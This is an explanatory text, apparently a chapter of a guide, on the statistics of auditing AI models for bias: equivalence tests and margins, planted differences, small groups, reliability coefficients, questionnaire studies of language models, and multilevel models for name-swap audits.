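To show that a gap is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. This test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it. The usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from drug regulation. One test checks that the gap is below the upper margin and the other that it is above the lower one. In practice, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether it lies entirely between the two margins.

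Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend this for audits of companies because it puts the burden of proof on the firm. They allow three verdicts. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the auditor has 1,700 decisions per group. The 90% interval then extends about 2.8 points on each side of the estimate.

- A measured gap of 1 point gives an interval from −1.8 to 3.8, and the model passes.
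- A gap of 9 points gives 6.2 to 11.8, and the model fails.
- A gap of 4 points gives 1.2 to 6.8, and the verdict is "insufficient information", even though the gap differs significantly from zero.

With 100 decisions per group, the interval extends 11.6 points on each side, so no model could pass, even with a measured gap of zero. Passing is impossible with fewer than about 540 decisions per group. An 80% chance of passing requires about 1,710 per group if the model has no true gap, and about 3,400 if the true gap is 2 points.

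Equivalence tests still depend on correct standard errors. Huang and Hooker tested whether a pricing variable was standing in for race in the prices that 34 car insurers quoted in Illinois. They compared the variable's effect on price in regressions with and without race. The standard formula overstates the random error in this comparison because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. The test flagged none of the insurers under that formula. With the corrected formula, the change in the variable's effect was statistically significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it was also large enough to count as proxy discrimination under the researchers' rule. Huang and Hooker present this as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer, because the data cover zip codes rather than individual customers and the industry disputes the measure of risk.

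### Who sets the margin

Statistics can't determine how large a gap is acceptable. Huang and Hooker take their margins from regulators: a 5% price difference, from a Colorado draft rule, and the familiar ratio of 0.80. Singh and colleagues suggest considering how unfair the practice that the model would replace is, such as current medical practice. That makes sense for deciding whether a model is an improvement, but it could make existing discrimination the standard.

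Evaluators sometimes choose the margin themselves. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) counts a speech detector as treating two groups of speakers the same if there is 99% confidence that its accuracy on them differs by less than 2 points. The paper defends this margin by showing that random splits of a small sample can fail the test through noise alone. This shows that the test is hard to pass with little data, but not that a 2-point difference is harmless.

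When a system makes millions of decisions, small gaps affect many people. If a million members of group B apply for jobs through a model, a 2-point gap means 20,000 fewer of them are shortlisted. This scale doesn't by itself increase the number of decisions the audit needs, but it is a good reason to set a narrower margin, which requires more data.

The result can also depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the gap in callback rates was 3.2 points, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.5, so the employers would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. But the ratio of the two rates is 0.67, well below the 0.80 threshold. Huang and Hooker avoid this problem by requiring a firm to pass on both measures.

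*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reports the narrowest margin that its data support. For a gap between groups, this margin is the size of the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors. In the audit with 1,700 decisions per group, a measured gap of 1 point would support a margin of 3.8 points. Readers can compare this margin with the largest gap they would accept, and the auditor cannot pick a margin to make the model pass.

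### Planting a difference

An auditor can also plant a difference of known size to check whether the audit would detect it. For example, the auditor can take two sets of names from the same group, for which the model shortlists 50% of applicants, and change a random tenth of the "yes" answers in one set to "no". This creates a 5-point gap. The auditor then runs the full analysis and repeats the process several hundred times with fresh samples. The share of runs that detect the gap is the audit's power. Runs with nothing planted give the false alarm rate.

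Altering answers that the scorer has already processed tests the statistics but not the earlier steps. To test more of the audit, the auditor can plant the difference in the model's instructions. For example, *Lost in Translation* adds a sentence asserting that stereotypes are true and checks whether the scores rise. It also plants shifts directly in its scores, and detects a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%.

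Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted differences in language models' rankings of emergency patients. The audit reliably detected differences of 0.25 and 0.50 rank positions but not 0.05 or 0.10. The published effect they were looking for was 0.067 positions, so failing to find it in these rankings could not rule it out. They relied mainly on equivalence tests with margins fixed in advance.

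Planted differences can also expose a rule that is too strict. *CleanScore* (2026) tests whether models do better on the public form of benchmark questions. Its rule required two confidence intervals to exclude zero, which kept false alarms to 0.4% or less. But with 200 audited items, the rule caught a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. One of the two intervals, used alone, would have caught it in at least 96% of audits. The researchers planned a larger audit after seeing these rates.

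### Small groups

For very small groups, even extreme treatment may not produce a significant result. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated that if a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections to show a significant disadvantage. They also calculated that if the system rejects 90% of applicants, a group with fewer than 35 members can't show a significant disadvantage even if all of them are rejected.

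Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian test for small groups, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the rates and gives a range of plausible gaps. The test handles small counts better than the usual formula, but the range is still wide when a group has few people. The researchers also found that in large groups, a fixed threshold of 10 points missed smaller gaps that were statistically significant.

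Another response is to leave small groups out. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates, if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the auditor's reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5 2023*.

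A percentage is a poor guide to noise, however. In an audit of a million applicants, a group of 15,000 falls below a 2% minimum but is easily large enough to study. In an audit of 500, a group of 15 makes up 3% and stays in the analysis, although its rate is very uncertain. A minimum based on the standard error would serve the statistical purpose better.

Some methods keep small groups but give them less weight. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a method by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A 30-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of the population then counts as 0.3 points, while a 3-point gap for half the population counts as 1.5. The smaller a group is, the larger its gap can be before the method counts it as unfair.

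Auditors of language models have less excuse for using small samples for minority groups, because in a name-swap audit they decide how many applications to send for each group. They can send as many for a small minority as for the majority, although they may run short of suitable names.

### Which mistake is worse?

Some people worry most about false accusations and want strong evidence before an auditor calls a model unfair. A false finding can damage a company's reputation, and Lum and colleagues point out that developers who retrain a model to fix a nonexistent gap will probably make it less useful for every group. Others, who worry most about missed harm, reply that when an audit wrongly clears a model, applicants suffer the unfair treatment, usually without knowing that an audit took place.

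With a fixed amount of data, reducing false positives increases false negatives, and vice versa. For a 5-point gap and 100 decisions per group, lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% cuts the power from 11% to 3%. Raising the level to 20% increases the power to 31%, but the test then flags one in five fair models as unfair.

The starting assumption matters even more. Singh and colleagues suggest that outside auditors assume a model is fair until the data show otherwise, since they aim to establish unfairness. Internal auditors may prefer to assume the model is unfair, so that they can conclude it is fair if the data show otherwise. With 100 decisions per group and a 5-point margin, outside auditors would almost always miss a 5-point gap, and internal auditors could never conclude that any model is fair.

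The threshold should depend on the purpose of the audit. A public accusation of discrimination requires a strict threshold, while a decision to investigate further can use a looser one, provided that the follow-up uses new data. A company that wants to call its model fair should have to pass an equivalence test. More data also eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed gaps. About 2,600 independent decisions per group would keep both the false alarm rate and the chance of missing a 5-point gap at 5%.

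## How is the reliability of a bias score measured?

Reliability, the share of score variation that reflects real differences, is a ratio of two variances:

reliability = true variance ÷ observed variance

Suppose an auditor runs the eight-group audit on another model, and the groups' shortlisting rates have a variance of 30 squared percentage points. With 100 decisions per group, random error accounts for about 25 of the 30, or five-sixths of the variation between groups. That leaves a true variance of about 5, so the reliability is about 5 ÷ 30 = 0.17.

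More data shrinks the error variance but not the true variance. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability an auditor can expect from k times as much data:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

According to *From Prompts to Constructs*, established psychological tests for people usually have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90. This audit would need 20 times the data, or 2,000 decisions per group, to reach 0.8. The error variance would then fall from 25 to 1.25, giving a reliability of 5 ÷ (5 + 1.25) = 0.8.

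The figure of 0.17 is very uncertain because it comes from only eight groups. Even if all eight had the same true rate, the variance would be 30 or more in about 30% of audits. A 95% confidence interval for the reliability is 0 to about 0.8, so the twentyfold increase is only a rough estimate.

If a model treats all groups alike, the true variance is 0 and so is the reliability, even with a million decisions per group. Low reliability can therefore mean either that the audit is noisy or that there are no differences to find. An auditor should also report the standard error, which distinguishes the two cases because it falls from 5 percentage points with 100 decisions per group to 0.05 points with a million.

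### Reliable for which comparison?

The same benchmark can be reliable for one comparison and unreliable for another. Suppose the true bias scores of a set of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each observed score has a standard error of 3. The reliability is 100 ÷ 109 = 0.92, so the benchmark ranks these models well.

Now suppose the auditor uses the benchmark to find out which of eight groups one of the models treats worst. Each group has an eighth of the questions, so the squared standard error rises from 9 to 72. If the groups' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 72), or about 0.05, and the ranking of groups is almost entirely noise.

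Reliability also depends on which models the auditor compares. If the models are similar, with true scores that have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the reliability of the model ranking falls from 0.92 to 0.5, even though the questions are the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, warns that a high overall coefficient can hide poor reliability among the best models. Once these models get nearly every item right, the items no longer separate them. The change in one model's score between two dates has its own reliability, which is often lower.

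### The main coefficients

Reliability coefficients differ in which source of variation they count as error.

| Coefficient | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest ICC | Run or random seed | Items, wording and scorer |
| Agreement between scorers | Scorer or scoring rule | The answers or word vectors being scored |
| Cronbach's alpha, split halves | Items | Instructions and scorer |
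| Parallel forms | Version of the test | Intended content and scorer |
| Generalizability coefficient | Several sources at once | Anything the auditor did not vary |

**Test-retest reliability.** The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Suppose an auditor runs an audit of four groups twice. The shortlisting rates are 40, 46, 52 and 58% in the first run and 46, 48, 60 and 62% in the second. The auditor splits the variation into variance components, the parts that come from each source:

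- The groups' averages over both runs have a variance of 61.7. Noise accounts for 1.7 of this, which leaves 60 for real differences between groups.
- The second run came out 5 points higher on average, which gives a component of 11.7 for runs.
- The variation that neither groups nor runs explain has a variance of 3.3.

Two common versions of the ICC treat the difference between runs differently:

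ICC(2,1) = groups ÷ (groups + runs + remainder) = 60 ÷ 75 = 0.80

ICC(3,1) = groups ÷ (groups + remainder) = 60 ÷ 63.3 = 0.95

ICC(2,1) counts the 5-point shift as error and treats the two runs as a sample of all the runs the auditor might have done. ICC(3,1) excludes the shift and applies only to these two runs. An auditor comparing each group's rate with a fixed threshold needs ICC(2,1), because a uniform shift can push a group over the threshold. The shift does not change the gaps between groups.

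A high test-retest coefficient can be easy to get. *From Prompts to Constructs* points out that a language model gives nearly identical results each time at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next word. But many people use models at higher temperatures, so these results may not represent ordinary use.

**Agreement between scorers.** ICC(3,1) also works for scorers who give numbers. For scorers who sort answers into categories, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

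kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two scorers each call 10% of answers stereotyped and agree on 90% of all answers. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For ratings on an ordered scale, a weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

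**Cronbach's alpha and split halves.** Alpha measures whether the items in a test agree with one another. For t items:

alpha = t ÷ (t − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

If models that score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. Ten items that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.2 give a total with a variance of 28 and an alpha of 0.71. Forty such items give an alpha of 0.91, even though any two of them are only weakly correlated.

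Van der Wal and colleagues note that a test made up of copies of one item would have perfect internal consistency. This is a concern for benchmarks built from templates, such as BBQ. An auditor can average the scores within each template before calculating alpha, so that near-copies aren't counted as independent evidence.

To estimate split-half reliability, the auditor correlates the scores on two halves of the test, for example the odd-numbered and even-numbered items. Each half is shorter than the full test, so the auditor applies the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the whole test. A correlation of 0.6 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.75. Alpha is roughly the average result over all possible splits.

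Alpha tends to be too low when some items reflect the trait more strongly than others. The Stanford chapter recommends McDonald's omega for AI benchmarks, where such differences are common. Omega gives each item a loading, a number for how strongly it reflects the trait. With the trait's variance set to 1:

omega = (sum of loadings)² ÷ ((sum of loadings)² + sum of the items' error variances)

To measure **parallel-forms reliability**, the auditor writes two versions of a test that are meant to be interchangeable, gives both to the same models and correlates the scores. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest treating the different instructions that researchers use with CrowS-Pairs as parallel forms.

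**The generalizability coefficient.** This coefficient, G, handles several sources of error together. For a benchmark that compares models using many items and one or more scorers:

G = M ÷ (M + MI ÷ items + MS ÷ scorers + R ÷ (items × scorers))

M is the true variance between models. MI measures how much the differences between models change from item to item, MS measures how much they change from scorer to scorer, and R is the remaining variance. Auditors can estimate these components with a multilevel model.

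Suppose M is 10, MI is 200, MS is 5 and R is 300. With 100 items and one scorer, G is 10 ÷ (10 + 2 + 5 + 3) = 0.50. Using 1,000 items raises G to 0.65, while using five scorers on the original 100 items raises it to 0.74. With one scorer, G cannot exceed 0.67 however many items the auditor adds. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.91 for ten times the items, which would be correct only if adding items averaged out every source of error.

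### The first thorough study of a bias measure

Word vectors are convenient for studying reliability because retraining them many times takes little compute. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained vectors on Wikipedia articles and two Reddit forums, one about science and one about history. For each of these three collections, they used two training algorithms with 32 random seeds each, which gave 192 sets of vectors.

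The gender bias score of a word such as "poetry" depends on a pair of gendered words, such as "father" and "mother", and on a scoring rule. Du and colleagues used 23 pairs and compared three rules:

- DB/WA takes the similarity between "poetry" and "father" and subtracts the similarity between "poetry" and "mother".
- RIPA measures how far the vector for "poetry" points in the direction that leads from "mother" to "father".
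- NBM takes the 100 words closest to "poetry", counts how many lean male and how many lean female, and divides the difference by 100.

The scores were mostly stable across random seeds. The intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1), was above 0.6 for most words and most gendered pairs. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.5 are poor and values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate. Scores for rare words were less stable. For one algorithm trained on Wikipedia, 0.1% of the words in the full vocabulary had values below 0.5, about ten times the share among 10,000 common words.

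Internal consistency was also usually acceptable. Alpha was at least 0.7 for most of the six lists of related words and for the set of gendered pairs. But it varied with the training text. The list of mathematical words was consistent in vectors trained on the science forum but often inconsistent in those trained on the history forum.

Agreement between the three scoring rules, as measured by ICC(3,1), was low for most words and pairs, even though the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. Differences in scale might explain part of the discrepancy. If one rule gives three words scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect but ICC(3,1) is only 0.20. Unless the researchers first put the scores on a common scale, the rules may agree better than the ICC suggests.

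Van der Wal and colleagues object that this comparison tests convergent validity (whether different measures of the same thing agree) rather than reliability. Human raters follow shared instructions, so disagreement between them suggests that the instructions are unclear or the raters careless. The three scoring rules share only an implied instruction to "rate how biased this is".

Averaging the rules' scores will help an auditor if the rules are interchangeable but noisy. If they measure different things, the average has no clear meaning, and the auditor has to choose the rule that fits the question. The objection seems right, because the rules define association differently and more data would not make their scores agree.

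Du and colleagues also examined why some words' bias scores were more reliable than others. The training algorithm explained 43% of the variation in agreement between rules and 18% of the variation in stability across seeds. They studied only gender bias in word vectors, and note that their results may not carry over to other kinds of bias or to models whose word representations change with context.

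### Questionnaires for language models

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gave 17 models three questionnaires written for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. The researchers counted how often a model's answers stayed the same after a change that should not affect them. On the sexism questionnaire, an average of 92% of answers stayed the same after the researchers changed the punctuation, 65% after they reversed the answer options, and 57% after they reworded the statements. People also change some of their answers when the wording changes, so the researchers gave both versions to 144 people for comparison. Overall, they judged the three questionnaires moderately reliable.

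Individual models varied widely around the averages. When the researchers reversed the options on the sexism questionnaire, one version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 kept 91% of its answers and a smaller version kept 19%. Choosing at random among the six options would keep about 17%.

The share of unchanged answers is also not a reliability coefficient. If every model always chose "slightly disagree", all of them would be perfectly consistent, but their scores could not be used to tell them apart.

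*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* shows that a high alpha can be misleading too. The study gave 56 models 29 questionnaire scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. When a high answer meant more of the trait on all or nearly all the items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a good test. When about half the items were reversed, alpha fell to around zero or below, and reached −0.52 on one task.

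The cause was the habit of agreeing, or more generally of favoring one end of the scale. Suppose one model tends to pick high numbers and another low ones. If all the items point the same way, the first model scores high on every item and the second scores low on every item, so the items agree and alpha is high. Reversed items separate the habit from the trait:

covariance of two items pointing the same way = trait variance + habit variance

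covariance of two items pointing opposite ways = trait variance − habit variance

When a scale has equal numbers of reversed and unreversed items, the habit largely cancels out, and alpha is high only if the models differ in the trait itself. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average agreement between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

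The study also estimated the habit's share of the variation as (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, where ρ is the correlation between the average raw answers to normal and reversed items. For neuroticism, ρ was 0.68 among the models and −0.82 among 20,993 people, so the habit accounted for 84% of the variation between models and 9% between people. Across the five personality traits, its share was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

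These results concern personality and risk-taking, and the tendency to agree was weaker in the ten proprietary models than in the open ones. But the sexism questionnaire has the same problem, because only six of its 22 items are reversed. A tendency to agree would raise a model's sexism score, and differences in that tendency between models would raise the questionnaire's alpha.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is more optimistic about such tests. It found that repeated questionnaires gave stable information that helped to tell models apart, though less so across languages. It also describes the validity of these questionnaires for AI as provisional. The two studies are compatible, because a habit can be as stable as a trait and just as useful for recognizing a model.

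### Can a reliable score predict behavior?

Random error weakens the correlation between a bias score and anything the auditor compares it with. Psychometricians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If a bias score with a reliability of 0.40 is compared with a perfectly reliable measure, the observed correlation will be at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63 on average. If both have a reliability of 0.40, the limit is 0.40. A weak correlation between a benchmark and real behavior may therefore be due to noise in either measure.

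In the study of sexism and racism questionnaires, the researchers also asked models to write reference letters for men and women, and to recommend neighborhoods to Black and white people moving to large US cities. All but the smallest model clearly recommended better-off neighborhoods to white users. Models that gave less sexist or racist answers on the questionnaires tended to show more social bias in these tasks. Attenuation can't explain this negative correlation, because it moves correlations toward zero but does not reverse them.

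The researchers suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger a model's safety training, while requests for letters or housing advice do not. Model size may also contribute to the result for racism. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighborhoods recommended to white and Black users grew steadily with size, and the largest model's gap was almost four times the smallest's. A small model may not have learned which neighborhoods are better off, in which case it cannot steer anyone toward them. With only 16 models in the comparison, chance could also have affected the correlations.

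Even a score with no random error may not predict how a model behaves in use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test that gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "nurse is", and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the model, so repeating the test gives the same score. They then had models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, all about the same 40 occupations.

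The researchers calculated three scores for each task: the average size of the gender gap, the overall lean toward men or women, and the tendency to follow occupational stereotypes. The rank correlations between the standard test and the realistic tasks averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. The standard test correctly identified the least biased of three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 for three of nine realistic scores, the number expected from picking at random.

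This evidence is limited because the comparison included only seven models, all now old. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The realistic scores also contain random error. The average gender gap is calculated from absolute differences, which noise inflates. If a model wrote equally often about men and women in an occupation, 30 texts would still show an average gap of about 15 percentage points, and 64 texts a gap of about 10. The researchers used 30 texts per occupation for Llama 2 and 64 for Google's Flan-PaLM, which could make Llama 2 look less balanced.

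The standard test's scores were perfectly repeatable only when its wording stayed the same. When the researchers tried ten versions of its sentence and ten versions of each realistic task on Llama 2, scores varied more on the standard test than on the realistic tasks.

The realistic tasks also predicted one another poorly, with average rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18 across nine models. A teacher who wants a model for English exercises should therefore test it on English exercises, because its scores on bedtime stories may be a poor predictor of its scores on exercises.

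## Why do repeated answers call for a multilevel model?

In the eight-group audit, each group's shortlisting rate had a standard error of 5 percentage points. That figure is correct only if the 100 decisions per group are independent. Suppose the auditor uses five names per group and sends 20 applications under each. If the model favors the name Emily, all 20 of Emily's applications benefit, so the last few add little to what the auditor learned from the first few.

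Observations that share a source of variation in this way form a cluster. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which serves as a reliability coefficient when an auditor repeats a test, here gives the share of the variance that lies between clusters. For clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (decisions per name − 1) × ICC

effective sample = number of decisions ÷ design effect

With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 100 decisions give about as much information as 51 independent ones. The standard error rises from 5 points to 7. Even if the model treats all eight groups alike, the gap between the highest and lowest groups will average about 20 points instead of 14.

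At a shortlisting rate of 50%, even an ICC of 0.05 means that the true rates for different names in the same group have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

Sending more applications under the same names soon stops helping. The effective sample can't exceed the number of names divided by the ICC, which here is 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100. With a million applications per name, the auditor would know the rates for those five names almost exactly, but would still be judging the whole group by five names. The standard error from the ordinary formula would keep shrinking anyway as applications were added. The last column of the table shows how often a test that ignores the names would find a "significant" difference between two groups that the model treats alike.

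| Names per group | Decisions per name | Decisions per group | Design effect | Effective sample | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 1.95 | 51 | 16% |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 10.95 | 91 | 55% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50.95 | 98 | 78% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 690 | 10% |

An auditor who allows for the names avoids these false alarms but misses many real gaps. Even with unlimited decisions, an audit with five names per group would detect a true gap of 10 points less than a third of the time.

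An audit can collect many answers to very few questions. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 43,200 responses from ten models on six workplace topics. Each model's score on a topic comes from 720 responses to a single pair of statements, such as "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers" and its reverse. The researchers translated each pair into 12 languages and repeated each statement 30 times at temperature 0, varying only the instructions around it. They then tested the 720 responses as if each were independent of the others.

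Guey and colleagues recognize that with so many responses even a negligible preference will be statistically significant, so they rely on effect sizes instead. But one pair of statements can produce a large effect that another pair on the same topic would not. The preference for female managers did go in the same direction in all 12 languages, so it doesn't depend on a single translation.

### Names and résumés

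Clustering by name affects the group gap because each name belongs to only one group. If the five names for group A happen to get favorable answers from the model, group A's rate goes up with no matching increase in group B's.

Differences between résumés largely cancel out when groups are compared, because every group has the same résumés, but some clustering can remain. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* uses four Black–White pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 job postings. The four pairs for one posting are not fully independent, because the model may favor White candidates more for some jobs than for others.

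Adding names is therefore often the most useful way to enlarge a name-swap audit. If the true rates of names within a group have a standard deviation of 11 points, five names per group give the gap a standard error of about 7 points from the names alone. With 40 first names per group, as in *Bias in the Tails*, this falls to 2.5 points. That study also gives the men and women in each racial group the same surname, so the surname's effect cancels in comparisons between men and women but not between races.

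### Averaging before testing: the case of word vectors

The word embedding association test (WEAT) measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two word vectors. If X and Y are the two sets of words for social groups and A and B the two sets of attributes, the auditor calculates for each word in X and Y:

s = average similarity to the words in A − average similarity to the words in B

WEAT = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

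Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, give an example with four words. "He" has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to the two words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 to the two in B, so its s is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. For "man", "woman" and "she", s is 0.3, −0.6 and −0.3. The average s is 0.4 for the male words and −0.45 for the female words. The WEAT score is the difference between these averages, 0.85, divided by the standard deviation of all four s values, 0.44, which is about 1.9.

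To get a p-value, the auditor splits the words in X and Y into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often a split produces a larger difference than the original split into X and Y.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that this procedure treats averages as if they were raw data. To illustrate, they simulated two groups of eight words and two sets of eight attributes, drawing every similarity from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, so that the data contained no social bias. Yet one sample, which they chose because it was unusual, had a WEAT score of 1.27 and a low p-value. When they tested the raw similarities instead, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.02 for the attributes in A and 0.22 for those in B. They then simulated 10,000 samples and report that about 38% had a WEAT score at least as extreme.

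The 38% figure does not fit the setup described. If all the similarities are independent, about 1% of samples should have a score of 1.27 or more in either direction, and about 5% should have a p-value below 0.05, as with any valid test. The chosen sample was significant because the researchers picked an unusual one.

However, their objection to the size of the score is sound. Averages vary less than the data behind them. In the simulation, the raw similarities have a standard deviation of 0.08, but s has a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing by the smaller number makes the difference look larger, and longer lists of attributes would shrink the divisor further. Two audits with the same difference in similarity can therefore produce very different WEAT scores.

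Averaging first also causes false alarms when the similarities share a source of error, which is likely with real words. One pleasant word may lie closer to male names, and another closer to female names, for reasons unrelated to pleasantness. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.04 from one attribute word to the next and average zero over all the words the auditor might have chosen. With the other numbers from the simulation, the test will report a significant difference in about 15% of audits. With 50 names per group instead of eight, the rate rises to about 46%. The test reshuffles the names but keeps the attribute words fixed, so it can't account for the choice of attribute words.

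Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a Bayesian hierarchical model, which is a multilevel model that begins with a prior distribution, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. They analyze every distance between words separately (distance is 1 minus similarity). For each word that identifies a group, such as "muslim", the model estimates four average distances:

- to attributes from the stereotype of that group
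- to attributes from stereotypes of other groups
- to neutral words, such as "hamburger"
- to words that describe people but carry no stereotype.

The model also estimates an overall average for each of the four categories. The averages for individual words vary around these overall averages.

The neutral and human words provide a baseline that earlier work lacked. An older measure, mean average cosine distance, averages the distances between group words and stereotypes and compares the result with 1, the distance expected for unrelated words. Researchers had treated a score of 0.859 for religion, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.141, as evidence of bias. In Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's data, 44% of the neutral words had a similarity to the religious words that was further from zero than 0.141.

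They applied the model to vectors trained on Google News, Reddit and the text used to train GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. In all three, words for a religion were no closer to that religion's stereotype than to those of other religions. In the Reddit vectors, gendered words were much closer to both male and female stereotypes (a distance of about 0.6) than to neutral or human words (about 0.9), but they were not clearly closer to the stereotype of their own gender. The clearest differences were for some individual gendered words.

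This is weaker than a finding of no social bias. The lists are short, the intervals are wide, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judge differences partly by whether two intervals overlap, a method they call crude. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is clear. The model also has no term for individual attribute words. The religion data contain 165 distances but only 11 attributes, so an unusual vector for "greedy" would affect 15 distances. The intervals may therefore still be too narrow.

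Looking at individual words also revealed a problem that a single score hid. A procedure for removing bias from the Reddit vectors raised the religion score from 0.859 to 0.934, with a p-value below one in a million. The hierarchical model showed that the procedure moved whole categories of words, including harmless words about people, and hardly changed the relative distances for most religious words. "Muslim" was still closer to the stereotype of Muslims than to other words.

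### A multilevel model for a name-swap audit

Suppose an auditor asks a model to score job applicants from 0 to 100. There are two groups with ten names each, 50 résumés and four wordings of the instructions. The model scores every résumé under every name and wording, which gives 2,000 scores per group. A suitable multilevel model is:

score = group + name + résumé + wording + (group × résumé) + (group × wording) + remainder

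- **Group** is a fixed effect. The regression estimates a separate average for each group, and the difference between these averages is the group gap.
- **Name, résumé and wording** are random intercepts. Each name, for example, raises or lowers all its scores by some amount. The regression treats the ten names as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much such names vary.
- **Group × résumé and group × wording** are random group slopes. They allow the gap itself to vary, so that the model may favor group A more on some résumés, or under some wordings, than on others.
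- **The remainder** is everything else, including randomness in the model's answers.

The model has no group slope for names because each name belongs to only one group. For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor would use a logistic version of the same model, which predicts the log-odds of a yes.

The regression gives a variance component for each random term. To find how much each adds to the uncertainty of the gap, the auditor divides it by the number of names, résumés, wordings or scores that average it out. For names and the remainder, the result is then doubled because each group has its own. Invented components might look like this:

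| Source | Variance component | Calculation | Adds to squared standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 100 | cancels | 0 |
| Wording | 9 | cancels | 0 |
| Name | 4 | 2 × 4 ÷ 10 | 0.80 |
| Gap varying by résumé | 8 | 8 ÷ 50 | 0.16 |
| Gap varying by wording | 2 | 2 ÷ 4 | 0.50 |
| Remainder | 50 | 2 × 50 ÷ 2,000 | 0.05 |

The total is 1.51, so the gap has a standard error of 1.2 points. An ordinary comparison of 2,000 scores with 2,000 others would give a standard error of about 0.4. With that smaller error, a measured gap of 2 points would appear to be nearly five standard errors from zero, when the correct figure is 1.6.

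Scores vary most across résumés, but that variation doesn't affect the gap. Over half of the gap's uncertainty comes from names, even though scores vary little across them. Doubling the number of names would cut the squared standard error by 0.40, while collecting two answers to every question instead of one would cut it by at most 0.025. Adding new wordings would also reduce it more than repeating the same questions.

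### What happens without slopes

A multilevel model can still give an incorrect standard error. If the auditor in this example included the random intercepts but left out both slopes, the standard error would fall from 1.2 to 0.9. If the auditor also left out the term for names, it would fall to 0.24.

Donnellan, Usami and Murayama (2023), in *Random Item Slope Regression*, studied this problem in psychology, where researchers often test whether something like age predicts people's scores on a questionnaire. The usual method averages each person's answers and runs a regression on the averages, which ignores that age may affect each item differently. Donnellan and colleagues prove that adding random intercepts for people and items leaves the estimate and its standard error unchanged. Only random slopes for the items change the standard error.

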